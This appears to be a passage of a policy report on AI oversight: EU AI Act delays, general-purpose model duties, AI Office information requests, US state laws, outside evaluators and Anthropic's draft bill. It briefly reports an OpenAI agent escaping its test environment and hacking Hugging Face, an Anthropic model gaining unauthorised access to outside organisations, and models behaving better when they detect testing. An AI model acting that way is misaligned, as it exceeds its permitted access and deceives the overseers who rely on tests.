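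In the invented example, keeping a tool off the market for 16 months would cost €1.6 million in lost benefits. Allowing its sale and checking it after 16 months would lead to an expected €960,000 of harm that an earlier check could have prevented. Ignoring fees, allowing the sale is better. The argument for postponement is therefore fairly good for biometric systems and for products that need a notified body.

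It is much weaker for the CV tool, whose provider has no assessor to wait for. The missing standards are also a weaker excuse than they seem. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act in the European Parliament, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary. The Act legally needs an enforcement structure in each country, and Caroli considers the governments' delays an even bigger factor than the late standards.

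The EU could have started some duties on time and delayed the rest. A provider did not need the standard or an authority's advice to write its documentation, test for differences between men and women, or register its tool. Delaying the other duties had some merit, because a small provider that designed its own tests in 2026 might have had to redo them when the standard came out, and it could not easily get advice before the authority existed.

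The EU also postponed the rules so late that careful companies had to keep preparing for the original deadline. The delay was part of a larger package that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. According to Caroli, the Commission could instead have proposed a separate amendment to the starting date alone, which might have passed in a couple of months. Banks were among those that welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

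Raposo objects for a different reason, arguing that the Act's problems are in its design and that a new date does not fix them. Common standards have to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be nearly meaningless in another. Few notified bodies can assess a product under several EU laws at once. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was not available may still lack that standard at the end of 2027.

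This criticism is partly unfair, because the amendments let one body assess a product under both the AI Act and the law for that type of product, and let assessors apply once for several designations. Raposo accepts that these changes may simplify the process considerably on paper, but expects their effect to depend on the number of qualified bodies. Experience with medical devices supports that view.

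Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of companies. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, makes a similar complaint out of concern for the people whom AI systems affect. If only well-resourced organisations can navigate the rules, the people most affected may be the least able to challenge a system. Time alone does not simplify the rules for a rejected applicant or a small provider.

The Commission originally proposed tying the starting date to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but may come before the standards are ready. Under the amending regulation, the Commission is to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. If they are late again, the EU will have to enforce the rules without them or postpone a second time, and governments that missed the first deadline have already seen that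 the EU is willing to postpone.

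## How are general-purpose and frontier models checked?

The 2026 postponement did not affect the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model a small company might use to build its CV tool. Providers' duties under these rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules do not require a conformity assessment.

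### Why not a conformity assessment?

A conformity assessment tests a system against its intended purpose. The provider of the CV tool can name that purpose, collect suitable CVs and decide how large a difference in results between men and women it will tolerate. The provider of the underlying language model can't do this, because its customers use the same model to rank applicants, translate leases, write software and plan laboratory experiments. An error rate that is harmless in a translation could be disastrous in a hospital, and customers keep finding uses that nobody tested. The AI Act therefore regulates systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing puts it.

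A check just before release may also come too late for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Product law is based on the assumption that a product does little harm before it leaves the factory, so a check just before sale is early enough. But in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An assessment just before release would have come too late to prevent that.

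Once a company gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose, the ordinary rules apply again. The CV tool must go through internal control whichever model it uses.

### What does the EU require instead?

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from these two duties. Every provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

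The information for downstream providers matters most for the CV tool. It has to describe the model's capabilities and limitations, such as often misreading dates in scanned documents, well enough for the tool's provider to meet its own duties. This information covers the model in general, and the model's provider does not have to explain why the model gave a particular CV a low score.

Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this is:

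training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's numerical weights, and tokens are the pieces of text in its training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

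Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

No harmonised standard specifies how to do any of this. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission points providers to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which it regards as comparable to a standard. But the Code is voluntary and, unlike a cited harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity. Providers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out.

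The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. Evaluators should have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They should also have enough access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards.

A provider can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if the provider looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions depend largely on the provider's own judgement, and the second could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce. The provider also chooses the evaluator. Even so, the Code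 provides for more outside scrutiny than internal control does.

### How has the AI Office used its powers?

The AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Unlike a notified body, the AI Office does not depend on the provider for fees or future work. But it evaluates a model only when it decides to, so a provider may never face an evaluation.

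The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September, so there may have been more than one batch. Mills reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright.

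Some requests concerned particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes questions about the attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent these requests after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. One difficulty is probably that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while a model that escapes from a test may not be on any market yet.

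Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also called the Act "fully enforced", but that can be true only of the parts that already apply, since the high-risk duties are still a year away. The requests for information appear to be the only publicly known use of the new powers over models so far.

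The AI Office may struggle to do much more. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, about one for each company that received a request, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, for downstream providers and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be the most valuable, because employees know things that their company's documents leave out.

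### What do California and New York require?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on developers publishing information. Both concern catastrophic risks, which California defines as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They do not cover harms such as an unfair rejection by a hiring tool.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
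|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, with broadly the same thresholds |
| What they publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
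| Mandatory outside verification | None | None |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only about a quarter of California's threshold.

Under SB 53, a large company must follow the framework it publishes and, for each new model, summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can say so and still comply. Companies can also leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not assign anyone to verify them. The state relies heavily on incident reports and on employee whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

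The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, while the EU can impose 3 per cent.

New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies and report on them every year. The office could supervise them more actively than any body under California's law, but it isn't required to test models. The maker of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon doesn't need an independent audit, although an employer in New York City needs one before using a covered hiring tool.

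### What have outside evaluators been given?

Some companies invite outside evaluators without being legally required to. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most of these assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. It adds that when evaluators do see confidential material, the company can substantially influence when they work, what they examine and what they publish.

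Two tests of OpenAI models by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, illustrate these limits. In 2025, METR wrote that it had tested the model o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software, so the model might have been capable of more. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, published later that year, describes better access, including answers to questions about the model's development and some of its complete written reasoning, which can be unfaithful, as the tests with hints showed. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it, and readers can't check whether this condition affected METR's conclusions.

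A test before release is also less informative if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Companies publish a great deal about their own models, but they decide what to disclose. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

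Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They could see decisions that never reach a published report, such as a choice to stop testing early. However, a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, and evaluators who share an office with the staff they examine may become reluctant to criticise them.

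### Audits of frontier companies

AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, wants outside scrutiny to be much more systematic. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines a frontier audit as rigorous third-party verification of a company's safety and security claims. The auditor would have deep, secure access to confidential information and would compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards throughout development and use.

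This partly solves the problem of purpose, because an auditor can check a claim such as "no unauthorised employee can copy the weights" or "we tested this version for help with cyberattacks before our staff used it" without knowing every use of the model. The audit can also cover the period before release, when the model already runs inside the company.

The proposal describes several levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would let a reader distinguish a two-week review from a year-long inspection. But the paper stresses that companies also need meaningful standards to be audited against and strong incentives to meet them. Without such standards, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept every promise in its framework, even if the promises were weak.

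### Anthropic's bill and Amodei's outline

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess frontier companies and their models periodically. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Companies could pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

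Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft neither sets standards for evaluators nor allows the department to set them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The pollution auditors in Gujarat competed in much the same way, and a ban on paying for a particular result would not have stopped them, because they hoped to win the next contract.

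The draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

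"Imminent" could be the hardest of these words to satisfy. If an evaluator finds that a model would help a novice produce a dangerous virus, the harm is foreseeable, but it may not be imminent until somebody decides to try, and by then the model could have millions of users. The court would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

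An administration could abuse the power to block models by targeting a company it disliked, which is a reason to involve a court. Hashim thinks Anthropic's own experience of this kind explains the draft. But a court could prevent such abuse while also weighing the danger of release. Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act, including in its rules on security and on models that escape containment.

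Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". It later conceded that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave laws on matters such as child safety in place.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published an outline for legislation that differs from the draft on most of the disputed points. Stanton (2026) describes its five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The last two principles would limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement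 and how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

| | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's outline (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| What the government could block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| Who decides | A federal court | The government, through a defined administrative process |
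| Grounds | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the thresholds | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| State laws | Overrides laws on frontier AI | States free to go further in most areas |

The outline differs most from ordinary conformity assessment in letting an authority block training, before there is a product. Licensing testers should also keep out incompetent ones, but it would not remove a tester's incentive to please the company unless the law also specified who chooses and pays the tester. "Unacceptable risk" still needs a definition that two testers would apply in the same way.

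*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. This argument is close to Shavell's conclusion that rules and lawsuits work best together.

Voluntary promises are much weaker than either proposal. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company that uses no outside evaluator can presumably argue that none was appropriate. Each company also sets its own risk thresholds, and the commitments are not legally enforceable.

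### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" based on fear-mongering. The worry is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can afford licensed testers and embedded evaluators far more easily than a new competitor. A limit on the pace of the whole industry could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit begins.

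Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related objection from the opposite political direction. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf argues, such a company is a poor choice to decide how the industry should be regulated.

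The October draft supports this objection, because Anthropic wrote the details itself and proposed unlicensed evaluators and a high barrier to blocking a model. The November outline supports it less, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. Amodei also argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since a single company that defects could endanger the public. Congress can accept that argument without letting Anthropic write the law. For instance, it could start from the FRONTIER Act or from the bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September, which Mills says would create a permanent AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

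Outside assessors can come to serve the interests of the companies they check, a problem known as capture. This is a stronger reason to stop companies from choosing the criteria and the assessors than to abandon outside checks, because a company has even more influence over the result when no outsider checks its frontier model.

### A mixed design for large platforms

EU law already combines checks before and after release for AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines. Recital 32 of the EU's amending regulation makes the Digital Services Act's rules on risk assessment, risk reduction and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The recital is not binding, but it shows how the Commission is expected to use the two laws together.

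Suppose a very large professional network adds a feature that ranks job applicants for employers. Under the Digital Services Act, the network must assess its systemic risks, including discrimination, every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds, and an independent auditor checks each year whether it met these duties. From December 2027, the ranking feature will also need internal control as a high-risk system.

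An applicant whom the network ranks 212th would therefore benefit from an outside audit. The law does not require one when a small provider sells the same tool directly to an employer. The auditor would mainly examine how the network handles risks across its users, and might never check why it ranked her 212th.

The recital also requires the company's consent before authorities can use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other. If the audit revealed that the feature marked down women's CVs, the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act could act on that finding and ask for the AI Office's opinion. But without the network's consent, the AI Office would apparently have to obtain the evidence again under its own powers to enforce the AI Act.
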